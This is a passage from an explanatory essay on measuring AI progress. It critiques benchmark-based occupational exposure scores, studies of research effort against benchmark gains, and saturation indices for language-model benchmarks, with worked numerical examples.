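A search can also miss publications about a benchmark because its name is awkward. The entries DARPAGC and DARPAUC, which appear to stand for DARPA's Grand Challenge and Urban Challenge for driverless vehicles, have no hits, presumably because the many publications about those races didn't use these names. Such errors don't cancel out, because each benchmark's share of publications is assigned to particular abilities. False matches for "drive" would overstate activity in computer vision, while missing the driverless races would understate activity in navigation.

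### From shares to abilities

The researchers chose 14 abilities by merging lists from psychology, the study of animal cognition and AI. They sort them into three groups:

- Abilities for dealing with people are communication, emotion and self-control, social interaction, and metacognition, which means judging one's own abilities and limits.
- Abilities for dealing with ideas are comprehension and expression, planning, memory, attention and search, conceptualisation (which includes learning and abstraction), and quantitative and logical reasoning.
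- Abilities for dealing with things are visual processing, auditory processing, navigation, and sensorimotor interaction, which covers perceiving and handling objects.

A group of AI researchers then filled in a table, the matrix R, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each ability. They entered a 1 if the ability was absolutely necessary to solve the benchmark and a 0 if it was not. Tolan and colleagues don't report how many people did this or how far they agreed, though they do for a similar table that links abilities to tasks at work. Six people filled in that table independently, discussed the results and then filled it in again, and their average level of agreement rose from about 81% to 88%.

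The next step is to combine b and R into a research intensity for each ability. As printed in the 2021 article, the equation for ability j is

aⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ

where rᵢⱼ is the entry for benchmark i and ability j. Taken literally, this counts the benchmarks that require an ability and divides by the total number of 1s in the table. The documents play no part in it, so a benchmark with ten thousand hits would matter no more than one with none.

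The researchers almost certainly did not calculate the intensities this way. Their chart of ability intensities has different values for 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2018, and its caption describes them as weighted by intensity. The table of abilities has no dates in it, so the printed equation would give the same values in every period. The two earlier papers state outright that the researchers multiplied R by b. The weighted form would be

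aⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢrᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Σₖ bᵢrᵢₖ

The mistake seems to be in the write-up, not the results, although Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2022) describe the step in the same way, without weights, in an extended abstract of *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI*.

When a benchmark required several abilities, the researchers in both 2020 papers divided its weight among them, so a benchmark with two abilities gave half its weight to each. The 2021 article describes a table of plain 1s and 0s and doesn't mention any division. Its chart of ability intensities also has a scale that runs to 0.0015, compared with 0.0010 for the same chart in the working paper. Since both charts cover the same number of benchmarks and the same years, the researchers may well have dropped the division, but the article doesn't confirm this.

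#### A worked example

Suppose a search of an archive finds documents for only three benchmarks. A photo test has 60 documents and requires vision. A reading test has 30 documents and requires comprehension and abstraction. A driving test has 10 documents and requires vision and movement.

If each ability a benchmark tests gets that benchmark's full count, vision receives 60 from the photo test and 10 from the driving test. Comprehension and abstraction receive 30 each from the reading test, and movement receives 10 from the driving test. These add up to 140, so the intensity of vision is 70/140, or 0.50. The table compares this with the other two ways to calculate it.

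| Method | Vision | Comprehension | Abstraction | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ability gets the benchmark's full count | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| The benchmark's abilities divide its count | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Documents ignored, as in the printed equation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Ignoring the number of documents makes movement look as important as comprehension, although people wrote three times as much about the reading test as about the driving test. Giving every ability the full count instead counts a benchmark once for each of its abilities, so a benchmark with five abilities would count five times. The reading test has half as many documents as the photo test, but each contributes 60 of the 140 units because the experts assigned the reading test two abilities.

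Both weighted methods have some merit. A paper on reading comprehension may advance comprehension and abstraction together, so it seems wrong to credit each with half a paper. But crediting each with a whole paper makes the result depend heavily on how finely the experts divided the mind into abilities. If they had treated abstraction as part of comprehension, the reading test would have had half the influence, even with the same papers.

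### From abilities to occupations

For the other half of the calculation, Tolan and colleagues looked at what people do at work. They took 59 tasks, such as reading letters or emails, lifting people and calculating prices, from two surveys of workers (the European Working Conditions Survey and the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills) and from O*NET, an American database of occupations. They then rated how much each task matters in each occupation on a scale from 0 to 1.

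They then worked out how much each occupation needs each ability:

1. Six annotators marked the abilities that each task absolutely requires. A mark counted if at least two of them made it.
2. The researchers multiplied each mark by the importance of the task in the occupation.
3. They sorted the tasks into 14 kinds of work and averaged within each kind, so that a kind of work would not count for more just because the surveys asked more questions about it.
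4. For each ability they added up the results, then scaled them so that an occupation's needs for all 14 abilities summed to 1.

The scaling reflects a judgement that progress in one ability affects a job less when the job also requires others. Tolan and colleagues compare a surgeon with someone who screens offensive images online. Both depend on vision, but better computer vision alone would affect the surgeon less, because an operation also requires skilled hands. After scaling, vision makes up a smaller part of the surgeon's total.

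The exposure of occupation o is the sum

Σⱼ wₒⱼ × aⱼ

where wₒⱼ is the occupation's need for ability j and aⱼ is the research intensity of that ability. Because the needs sum to 1, this is a weighted average of research intensities. A demanding job doesn't score higher than an easy one just for being demanding. It scores higher if more of its needs fall on abilities that people write about a lot.

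The choice between the two weighted methods can change the ranking even when the documents, the experts' table and the jobs stay the same. Suppose a records clerk's needs are 60% comprehension, 30% abstraction and 10% vision, and a warehouse worker's are 60% movement, 30% vision and 10% comprehension. If each ability in the worked example gets the full count, the clerk has an exposure of 0.24 and the warehouse worker 0.21. If the abilities divide the count, the clerk drops to 0.20 and the warehouse worker rises to 0.24.

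### What the method found for 2008 to 2018

Most research activity went to five abilities: visual processing, attention and search, comprehension, conceptualisation, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Over the decade, the shares of visual processing and of attention and search clearly rose. The shares of planning, comprehension, emotion and reasoning fell slightly, and most others stayed about the same. Tolan and colleagues point out that a falling share need not mean less research. They cite an estimate that investment in AI research was doubling every one to two years and conclude that work on every ability was growing.

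In their working paper, Tolan and colleagues fitted trend lines to the shares of individual benchmarks. The share of the CIFAR image sets grew by about 0.6 percentage points a year, while UCI's fell by about 0.8. MNIST's share grew by about half a point a year, although systems had little room left to improve on it.

Social interaction and metacognition had almost no research intensity, partly because of the choice of benchmarks. The working paper shows how the 328 benchmarks divide among the abilities before any documents are counted. Attention and search gets the equivalent of 73 benchmarks, comprehension 71 and visual processing 67. The five leading abilities together have 87% of the total. Navigation, sensorimotor interaction and social interaction get about two benchmarks each. Metacognition gets none, so its intensity in that version would have been zero however many papers researchers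 wrote about it.

The indicator can't distinguish an ability that researchers neglect from one that they study without benchmarks. Tolan and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They suggest that the low figures for social abilities may be due to a lack of suitable benchmarks, and that robotics has few benchmarks because they are difficult to build and maintain.

#### The ranking of occupations

The exposure scores use the research intensities for 2018. Tolan and colleagues turned the scores into percentiles, so a score of 0.714 for doctors means that doctors rank higher than roughly 71% of the occupations, not that AI can do 71% of a doctor's work. To see how much the ranking depended on the annotators, the researchers recalculated it with one standard deviation fewer and one standard deviation more marks in the table that links abilities to tasks.

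| Occupation | Exposure score | With fewer marks | With more marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrotechnology engineers | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.941 |
| Software developers and analysts | 0.983 | 0.992 | 0.882 |
| General office clerks | 0.798 | 0.857 | 0.664 |
| Locomotive drivers | 0.723 | 0.966 | 0.252 |
| Medical doctors | 0.714 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Retail and wholesale managers | 0.370 | 0.193 | 0.857 |
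| Heavy truck and bus drivers | 0.227 | 0.303 | 0.303 |
| Waiters and bartenders | 0.042 | 0.059 | 0.244 |
| Street vendors (excluding food) | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.328 |

Engineers, software developers and mathematicians are among the most exposed workers, and cleaners, kitchen assistants and waiters are among the least. Exposure tends to rise with wages. Tolan and colleagues contrast this with earlier waves of automation, which by some accounts mainly displaced middle-wage workers. They stress that exposure does not mean replacement, and think AI is more likely to help people in the exposed occupations than to take their jobs.

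The broad pattern is more reliable than the position of any one occupation. When the number of marks changes, doctors keep nearly the same rank, but retail managers move from the bottom fifth to the top fifth, and locomotive drivers fall from near the top to roughly the bottom third. This check doesn't cover doubts about which abilities the benchmarks require or about false matches in AITopics, so the true uncertainty is larger.

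Most of the exposure comes through abilities for dealing with ideas, especially comprehension, attention and search, and conceptualisation. Visual processing is one of the most heavily researched abilities but contributes very little, largely because an ability counts only if it is absolutely necessary for a task. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues explain that reading a manual does not inherently require vision, because a blind person can read it in Braille. The list of tasks also lacked separate entries for navigation and for processing unstructured sights and sounds. The low score for truck drivers is therefore weak evidence about the prospects for driverless trucks.

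### Keeping the indicator up to date

Tolan and colleagues present easy updating by others as an advantage of their method. The list of benchmarks came from a related project, the AIcollaboratory. Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez (2020), in *AI Watch Methodology to Monitor the Evolution of AI Technologies*, describe it as a repository of AI results for the European Commission's monitoring service, with yearly updates planned. Its basic record is a result, which includes the system, the test, the procedure and the score. The plan was to track new tasks, participants and scores, and to measure activity in each area by the number of publications and results. Experts would then use the data to assess trends and challenges.

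The AIcollaboratory therefore keeps the scores that the exposure study left out. Its founders hoped to get from results on individual tasks to more general capabilities, and they warn against treating specific systems' progress on specific tasks as the progress of AI.

They named three main sources: Papers With Code, the EFF notebook, and OpenML, a platform where researchers share datasets and experiments. The published exposure scores still describe the research of 2018. Anyone repeating the exercise now would need new sources, because Papers With Code and the EFF notebook are no longer active, and a new list of benchmarks, because the old one predates most of the tests that developers use for today's language models.

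### Effort and the assumption of progress

Tolan and colleagues write that a growing number of documents about a benchmark is "not an indication of progress", although they presume that effort will eventually lead to some progress. They then adopt the working assumption that "a high relative intensity corresponds to breakthroughs or significant progress" with practical applications in the short term.

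The exposure scores, unlike the count itself, rely on the assumption that research effort will produce more capable AI systems. Suppose researchers publish a great deal about logical reasoning, and accountants use logical reasoning at work. Research effort then overlaps with what accountants do. To conclude that AI is likely to affect accountants, one also has to assume that the effort will produce systems that reason better. Within the limits of the data, the ranking is reasonable evidence of overlap, but it is no more reliable as a forecast than this assumption.

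The researchers acknowledge that breakthroughs don't always come where most of the effort goes, and that a busy field may turn out to be a dead end. They support the assumption with machine translation and object recognition, where clear progress followed intense research. But two successes picked in hindsight don't show how often intense research on a benchmark produces nothing.

The team's wording became more careful. The abstract of the 2020 working paper describes the 328 benchmarks as a way to evaluate "progress in AI techniques", and the paper calls its result an AI impact score. The 2021 abstract describes them as a way to evaluate "research intensity", and the paper usually calls the result an AI exposure score.

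Martínez-Plumed and colleagues propose a use better suited to a measure of effort. They run the calculation backwards, starting with an occupation and working out which benchmarks would need more research for AI to affect it. For office clerks, these include benchmarks on extracting information and answering questions. They found very low correlations between workplace needs and actual research activity. They see the model's main merit as "prescriptive" rather than predictive, because it can help funders set priorities. Funders need to know where effort is going now, and document counts are a direct, if rough, way to find out. But funders who pay for more work on a benchmark presumably want it to produce better systems, not just more papers.

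## Does more research on a benchmark mean more progress on it?

A publication count tracks what AI systems can do only if publications reflect research effort, effort produces better scores, and better scores reflect greater ability. These relationships also have to stay much the same over time, or 500 papers would indicate different amounts of progress in 2015 and 2025.

Each step from the number of documents to gains in ability loses information. Suppose the number of documents correlates with effort at 0.8, effort with gains in score at 0.8, and gains in score with gains in ability at 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation. If nothing else connects documents with ability, they correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The number of documents would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in ability gains.

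Leaked test items and faulty grading make benchmark scores a less reliable measure of ability. Document counts have also become a less reliable measure of research effort. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, report that developers now establish and compare their models' abilities largely in press releases and company blog posts instead of peer-reviewed papers. Tolan and colleagues used document counts to estimate which jobs AI would affect, so they had to assume that more research effort on a benchmark leads to better scores. Several studies offer evidence on that assumption.

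### Papers and scores in a simple model

Tolan and colleagues observe that research is usually busiest where people think a breakthrough is happening or about to happen. Researchers pay less attention to problems that are already solved or still too hard.

An invented formula, which nobody has fitted to data, illustrates what this does to a count. Let p be the best score on a benchmark, from 0 to 1, and suppose that

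papers per year = 1,000 × p(1 − p)

| Best score | Papers per year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90 |
| 30% | 210 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 70% | 210 |
| 90% | 90 |

A benchmark on which the best system scores 10% gets 90 papers a year, and so does one on which the best system scores 90%. The same count can occur before or after research on a benchmark peaks, so readers can't use it to judge whether AI can do the task.

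A best score never falls, so in the model, a publication count that grew over several years would mean that the score was still below 50%, and one that shrank would mean that it was above. But in practice, researchers also leave a problem because they have lost hope or found something more interesting, and some stay long after it is solved, as they did with MNIST.

Papers and progress can also be correlated when papers have no effect on progress. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, assume that a score p depends on an underlying level of technology A:

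p = A / (1 + A)

If A grows at a constant rate g, the score rises at a rate of g × p(1 − p), which is slow at first, fastest at around 50%, and slow again near the ceiling. Under the invented formula, papers and yearly gains therefore rise and fall together, although the papers do nothing to raise the score. We also can't infer g from the number of papers, because two benchmarks with equal scores would get the same number even if technology advanced twice as fast on one of them.

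### Who sets the records

Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, found that some papers are more likely than others to set a record. This makes the number of papers a less reliable guide to how many records to expect. They took 25 popular benchmarks from Papers With Code, with about 2,000 results in total, and linked each result to its paper. They then grouped researchers and institutions into communities, using links beyond co-authorship, and compared these communities' activity, jumps in performance and efficiency.

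Communities were more likely to improve the best score if they spanned several institutions and kept working on the benchmark. The European Commission, whose researchers took part in the study, reports that the most successful communities tended to combine universities with companies, and that including a technology giant such as Google or Microsoft raised a community's chances. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), summarizing the study in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, add that the universities were mostly American or Asian.

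This gives some support to the idea that more effort brings more progress, since a persistent community presumably makes more attempts. But it also suggests that 80 papers by occasional entrants will produce fewer records than 80 papers by a few persistent groups backed by a large company, even though the publication count is the same. And because technology companies bring computing power as well as researchers, the advantage may come as much from money as from persistence.

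Martínez-Plumed and colleagues didn't design their study to determine whether scores improve faster on benchmarks that attract more research. All 25 of their benchmarks were popular, so they had no neglected group for comparison, and they warn against extrapolating beyond their selection. Ott and colleagues mapped 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. In computer vision, they found a wide range of patterns that "elude simple narratives about benchmark intensity and progress".

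### An index of record results

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, studied AI as a whole. They wanted a measure of progress that would not run out when a test did, so they built one in much the way that financial firms build a stock market index. Their Aggregate State of the Art index draws on 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset from Papers With Code, of which only 1,106 have ten or more results. The calculation goes day by day:

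1. For each new record, find the proportional improvement over the previous best. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 55% is an improvement of 10%.
2. Average the day's improvements, weighting each benchmark by the number of results that people have reported on it so far.
3. Multiply this average by the number of records set that day, divided by the number of benchmarks added in the past year.
4. Compound the daily growth rates, like interest on savings. The published series is the logarithm of the result, scaled so that 2009 equals 1.

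Suppose two records are broken on the same day, one by 2% on a benchmark with 90 results and the other by 20% on a benchmark with 10 results. The simple average improvement is 11%, but the weighted average is only 3.8%, because the first benchmark counts nine times as much. If 1,000 benchmarks were new in the past year, the index grows by 3.8% × 2/1,000, or 0.0076%.

The index therefore partly measures research activity. Popular benchmarks get more weight, and more records raise the index even if each is a small improvement. If the index rose with the number of papers, this would be partly because both measure research activity.

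The index also depends on whether researchers report accuracy or error. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% is an improvement of 5.6%, but the same result reported as a fall in error from 10% to 5% is an improvement of 50%. Besiroglu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the ratio of right to wrong answers. On their scale, going from 90% to 95% is as large an advance as going from 50% to 68%, since each multiplies the ratio by about 2.1.

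#### Computers, researchers and output

To explain progress, Douglas and Verstyuk used a standard formula from economics:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Here Y is output, K is the stock of computing power in the United States, L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts working there, and A is the combined productivity of K and L. The exponents come from industry accounts. In American research and development, employees receive about 80% of the value that firms add, and the researchers assumed that the rest reflects the contribution of equipment.

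The formula explains why AI papers and patents have doubled only about every ten years while computing power has doubled roughly every two. Computing power grows 32-fold in ten years, and 32^0.2 is 2, so the formula gives one doubling of output per decade if the number of workers stays the same.

Douglas and Verstyuk then compared the formula with six measures of output. The fit below is the share of each measure's variation that the formula explains.

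| Measure of output | Fit | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 0.93 | 25 |
| AI papers | 0.88 | 26 |
| Chess engine ratings | 0.79 | 22 |
| Aggregate State of the Art index | 0.73 | 14 |
| Language modelling | 0.71 | 9 |
| Image classification | 0.66 | 12 |

Papers, patents and scores are all outputs of research here, while the research effort consists of workers and computers. So the good fits don't show whether more papers lead to better scores, and the growth rates suggest that papers are a poor guide to progress on benchmarks. The benchmark measures, including the index, double every two and a half to three years. At that rate, the index would rise 10- to 16-fold over a decade in which the number of papers doubled.

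Douglas and Verstyuk think the most likely gap in their data is computing power. They assumed that AI research uses a constant fraction of the country's computers, but that fraction has probably grown. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had revenue equal to 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001, 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022. The computing power used to train milestone models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022. If the stock of AI computing had grown that quickly, the formula would fit the index and most of the other measures better but the number of papers worse, so the number of papers doesn't seem to reflect whatever sped up the rest.

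They conclude that growth in computing power has been the main driver of AI progress. By their formula, 10% more workers raise output by about 8% and 10% more computing power raises it by only about 2%, but computing power has grown much faster than the number of workers. The 8% and 2% figures follow from the formula's exponents, which describe how American research firms divide their income, not what happened when AI laboratories hired people or bought computers.

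### Why matching trends prove little

If the number of papers doubles every ten years and an index of scores doubles every three, both at constant rates, then plotting the logarithm of the index against the logarithm of the number of papers gives a straight line. The fit is 1.00 and the slope is 3.3, so an analyst might report that 1% more papers brings a 3.3% higher index. But electricity use, student numbers or anything else that grew steadily over the same years would fit just as well.

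A real connection between the amount of research and scores could also take several forms. More research may raise scores. Rising scores may attract researchers, as Tolan and colleagues' remark about breakthroughs implies. Or cheaper computing may increase both, by improving systems and making experiments affordable to more people. Steady growth looks the same in each case. To tell them apart, an analyst has to find departures from the trend, such as a year in which the number of papers jumped for an unrelated reason, and see how scores changed afterwards. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that a few decades of annual figures, each closely related to the one before, amount to a small sample.

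Economists who study research productivity have met this problem in many fields. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the methods for estimating an equation that is usually written as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

where A is the level of a technology, I is research effort, θ is a constant, β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances, and λ measures how much more effort speeds it up. If λ is zero, effort makes no difference. Erdil and colleagues argue that a serious measure of effort should at least fit the data better than an equation with λ set to zero. In practice, they report, often none of the available measures does so by a significant margin. That is probably a sign of thin data more than of useless research, but it means that a good many plausible measures of effort fail a very easy test.

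Part of the difficulty is deciding whose effort to count. For chess programs, an analyst could count the people who work on the leading engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. The narrower count will often grow much faster when a field is new, because it starts from a lower base. The open-source engine Stockfish jumped in efficiency in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. Neither count would include all the research behind that jump, because most of the work on neural networks had nothing to do with games. A count of papers that mention chess would have missed that work as well.

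### What extra effort buys

Comparing individual results gives better evidence than comparing national trends, because at any one time some teams have more people or computers than others. Besiroglu and colleagues compared 136 deep-learning results from 2012 to 2021, 96 on ImageNet and 40 on COCO. They measured how much each result improved on the models that other papers used as a baseline at the time, and estimated the computing power behind it and the "human capital" of its authors.

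A 1% increase in human capital was associated with about 0.3% faster progress, and a 1% increase in computing power with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress. Doubling human capital would therefore be associated with progress a little over 20% faster. More effort seems to speed up progress, but with steeply diminishing returns.

This is still a correlation, since strong teams may also pick more promising problems. The measure of human capital is also very different from a count of papers. Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a paper's citations and its journal's standing from its authors' track records, then used the network's summary of the authors to estimate the team's strength. They did this because simpler measures, including the number of papers the authors had already published, predicted these outcomes much less well.

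Research effort can grow tenfold without progress speeding up. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an article in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, describes a 2020 master's thesis in which Besiroglu measured effort by the number of different authors publishing on a topic. In computer vision, that number rose about tenfold, but progress, as tracked by 56 measures, did not speed up. The same was true of language processing and of machine learning on graphs (networks of connected points).

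The two results are compatible. With an effect of 0.3, ten times the effort should double the speed of progress if nothing else changes. But each advance uses up some of the easier ideas, and the extra effort may only have made up for that.

The same thing happens outside AI. Bloom, Jones and colleagues report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their work on medicine is the closest parallel to counting papers on a benchmark. They measured effort against a disease by the number of journal publications or clinical trials about it, and progress by the years of life saved, according to What's New Under the Sun. For some periods, mostly before 1990, a constant amount of research brought constant or growing gains. Over the long run, though, the number of publications for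 each year of life saved rose.

Steady progress on a benchmark may therefore require a growing number of papers, and a constant number may mean that progress is slowing. The research can still be useful in either case. In the book *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes competition on leaderboards as the main way machine learning has advanced. If he is right, some of the work included in publication counts was indispensable. But Hardt also regards the success of benchmarks as more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson.

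The average improvement in scores per paper is probably changing now that AI systems do part of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model AI capability as the product of better algorithms and more computing power for training, with both people and existing AI systems improving the algorithms. They measure capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. By their rough estimate, each one-point rise on that index since the launch of coding agents has made AI research about 9% more productive, and the effect has been growing. A laboratory could then improve its scores faster without adding researchers or publishing more papers.

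### The trends of 2008 to 2018 in hindsight

Tolan and colleagues' figures can now be compared with later progress. Between 2008 and 2018, the shares for visual processing and for attention and search rose, while those for comprehension and for quantitative and logical reasoning fell slightly. Someone who took a rising share as a sign of coming progress would have expected vision and search to advance most, and language and mathematics to fall behind.

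Progress on language sped up almost immediately. Ott and colleagues found that record results on language benchmarks brought only modest improvements until 2018, and that large ones clustered in 2018 and 2019. Their measure exaggerates the change somewhat, because it expresses each improvement as a fraction of the total gain on that benchmark. A benchmark with few records therefore shows large jumps automatically, and researchers were launching many new language benchmarks in those years. But other evidence points the same way. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year.

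Document counts did little to predict the progress of the new language models. SQuAD, a 2016 reading test that helped make many of these models well known, had well under 1% of the hits in every year up to 2018, while the game of Go averaged 17%.

Mathematics advanced some years later. By 2024, the leading language models could solve newly written grade-school problems, and by 2026 GPT-5.6-Sol could solve most of the problems on a corrected physics benchmark. Vision, whose share was rising, advanced as well, but a forecaster who expected little progress in language and mathematics because their shares were falling would have been badly wrong.

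#### Shares, levels and forecasts

The amount of research on a topic could grow rapidly even as its share fell, because AI research as a whole was expanding so fast. Investment that doubles every two years, the slower of the rates that Tolan and colleagues cite, grows 32-fold in a decade. If total research had grown at that rate while comprehension's share slipped from 20% to 18%, research on comprehension would still have grown almost 29-fold. The declines in the data were small, and it would have been a mistake even in 2018 to read them as a loss of interest.

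The levels of research activity also looked much better than the trends. Comprehension and quantitative reasoning were both among the five abilities with the most research activity, so someone who ignored the trends and picked the five busiest areas would have picked both. Five abilities chosen at random from the 14 would include both about 11% of the time (5/14 × 4/13).

Tolan and colleagues write that research intensity is "not necessarily a good proxy of future AI progress" and that such progress is impossible to predict. They do claim that their method gives a sensible approximation of where AI may have more impact in the short and medium term. For language and reasoning, that claim has held up reasonably well when judged by the levels of research intensity rather than the trends. In the same 2021 article, they also write that large language models might have new effects on comprehension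 and communication. They attribute the models' then-recent progress to expensive computing, which a count of documents does not measure.

However, the 11% makes the success of the levels look more impressive than it is. Language and mathematics are the examples that stand out in hindsight, and general-purpose models have since improved on so many benchmarks at once that almost any choice of five abilities would have included some successes. More importantly, the documents may have contributed little to the ranking. The five leading abilities already accounted for 87% of the 328 benchmarks on the team's list before anyone counted documents. Comprehension ranked high largely because researchers had built many tests of it. The trends did depend on the documents, and they were in the wrong direction.

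## What does saturation do to scores and to counts?

Between 2008 and 2018, document counts were a poor guide to where AI was heading. One weakness of such counts is that people may keep writing about a benchmark long after the best systems have mastered it, or may stop writing about it because it has been mastered. At that stage, scores can't rise much even if a system keeps improving.

Suppose a system's ratio of right to wrong answers doubles every year. If its score starts at 50%, it rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and then 97%. The yearly gain shrinks from 17 points to 3. On a chart of the scores, progress would appear to have almost stopped, although the ratio doubled every year.

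### When is a benchmark saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are so close together that chance could explain the differences, and are also near the highest achievable score. If the scores are close together but well below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, and it may become useful again when a new kind of model arrives. People often call a benchmark saturated once systems match humans on it, but this definition leaves out human performance because two models can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other.

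To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues calculate an index S between 0 and 1:

1. Take the five best models. Call the highest score s₁ and the fifth-highest s₅.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap between them, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance with other questions of the same kind: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m], where m is the effective number of test items.
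3. Divide the gap by the standard error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
4. Calculate S = exp(−R²).

If all five models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. The larger the gap is relative to chance variation, the closer S gets to 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01, and very low below 0.01.

Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of items, n, whereas the textbook formula uses n itself. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they worried that using n would make the standard errors of the largest benchmarks so small that those benchmarks would look unsaturated almost regardless of the scores.

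Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on a test of 1,000 items. The formula uses the square root of the number of items, about 31.6, so the standard error is √(0.1126 / 31.6), or about 0.060. R, the gap of 0.02 divided by the standard error, is about a third, and S is about 0.89, which counts as high saturation. If the formula used all 1,000 items instead, the standard error would be 0.011, R would be 1.88 and S would be about 0.03, which counts as low saturation.

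### How far to trust the index

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their choices mattered by changing them one at a time and comparing the results with the default.

| Change to the default | Rank correlation with the default | Benchmarks that keep their label |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Number of items ignored (m = 1) | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| Full number of items (m = n) | 0.92 | 18.3% |

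The order of the benchmarks holds up well, as they conclude, and they add that most of the changes are to a neighbouring label. But a statement such as "nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" depends on the labels, and only 11 of the 60 benchmarks keep their labels when the full number of items is used.

The published figures for five benchmarks show how this happens. The last column below uses the same formula and scores, but with the full number of items.

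| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | S with √n | S with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

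The order is the same in both columns, but every label changes. The square root gives the more sensible answer for MATH-500, where all five models score at least 98.2% and the best solves only five more problems than the fifth. It seems to overstate the uncertainty for TruthfulQA, where the gap is 6.7 points on more than 800 questions. Akhtar and colleagues write that this gap exceeds the evaluation uncertainty, but their formula gives a standard error of 8.6 points.

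Switching to the full number of items wouldn't by itself fix the index. If five models were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best and worst scores would typically be about 1.6 standard errors apart. S would then be about 0.07, which counts as "low saturation" even though the benchmark can't distinguish the models. The labels only make sense with the larger standard errors that the square root produces, so S is better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

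The index also doesn't test the second condition in the definition. It treats the highest score so far as the ceiling, so the best model is always at it, whether that model scores 99% or 40%. LiveBench has the highest S of the five benchmarks, although its best models score about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation. Finding the real ceiling usually means inspecting the items, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, where faulty tests may have put the ceiling closer to 84% than 100%.

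### Sixty language benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues chose their benchmarks by first going through 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. These reports mentioned 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept those that appeared in at least five reports, were text-only, and had clear scoring and reasonably current leaderboards. They then added others to fill gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual tests. The final 60 were between one month and nine and a half years old.

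Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation by the index, 14 of them very high. Some of the 29 have presumably stagnated below their ceilings, but even on those, the leading models' scores are too close together to help much in choosing between the models.

#### Age and size

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60 between these groups. The high rate among the newest benchmarks is perhaps more striking than the increase with age.

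Age mattered more when Akhtar and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted S from all the properties they had recorded, including age, number of items, citations, answer format and language. Age and number of items had the most consistent effects. The regression accounts for about 88% of the variation in S, but with so many properties and only 60 benchmarks, part of that fit may be due to chance. However, the sample could understate the effect of age, because it leaves out old benchmarks that developers had already stopped reporting by 2022.

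The effect of size is partly built into the formula. If the test in the earlier example had 16,000 items instead of 1,000 and the scores were still 95% and 93%, S would fall from 0.89 to 0.64. More items make it easier to detect small differences between models, but the regression can't show how much large tests also differ in other ways, such as covering a wider range of difficulty.

#### Private tests and other safeguards

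Benchmark makers often keep their questions secret so that models can't train on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and rejected the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support that conclusion. If secrecy halved the rate of saturation, we would expect about one of those four to be saturated instead of two, and that difference could easily be chance.

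The comparison of answer formats is sounder, with 28 benchmarks offering fixed options and 31 requiring a free answer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between these formats either. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which suggests that harder or more varied questions help delay saturation.

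#### Citations

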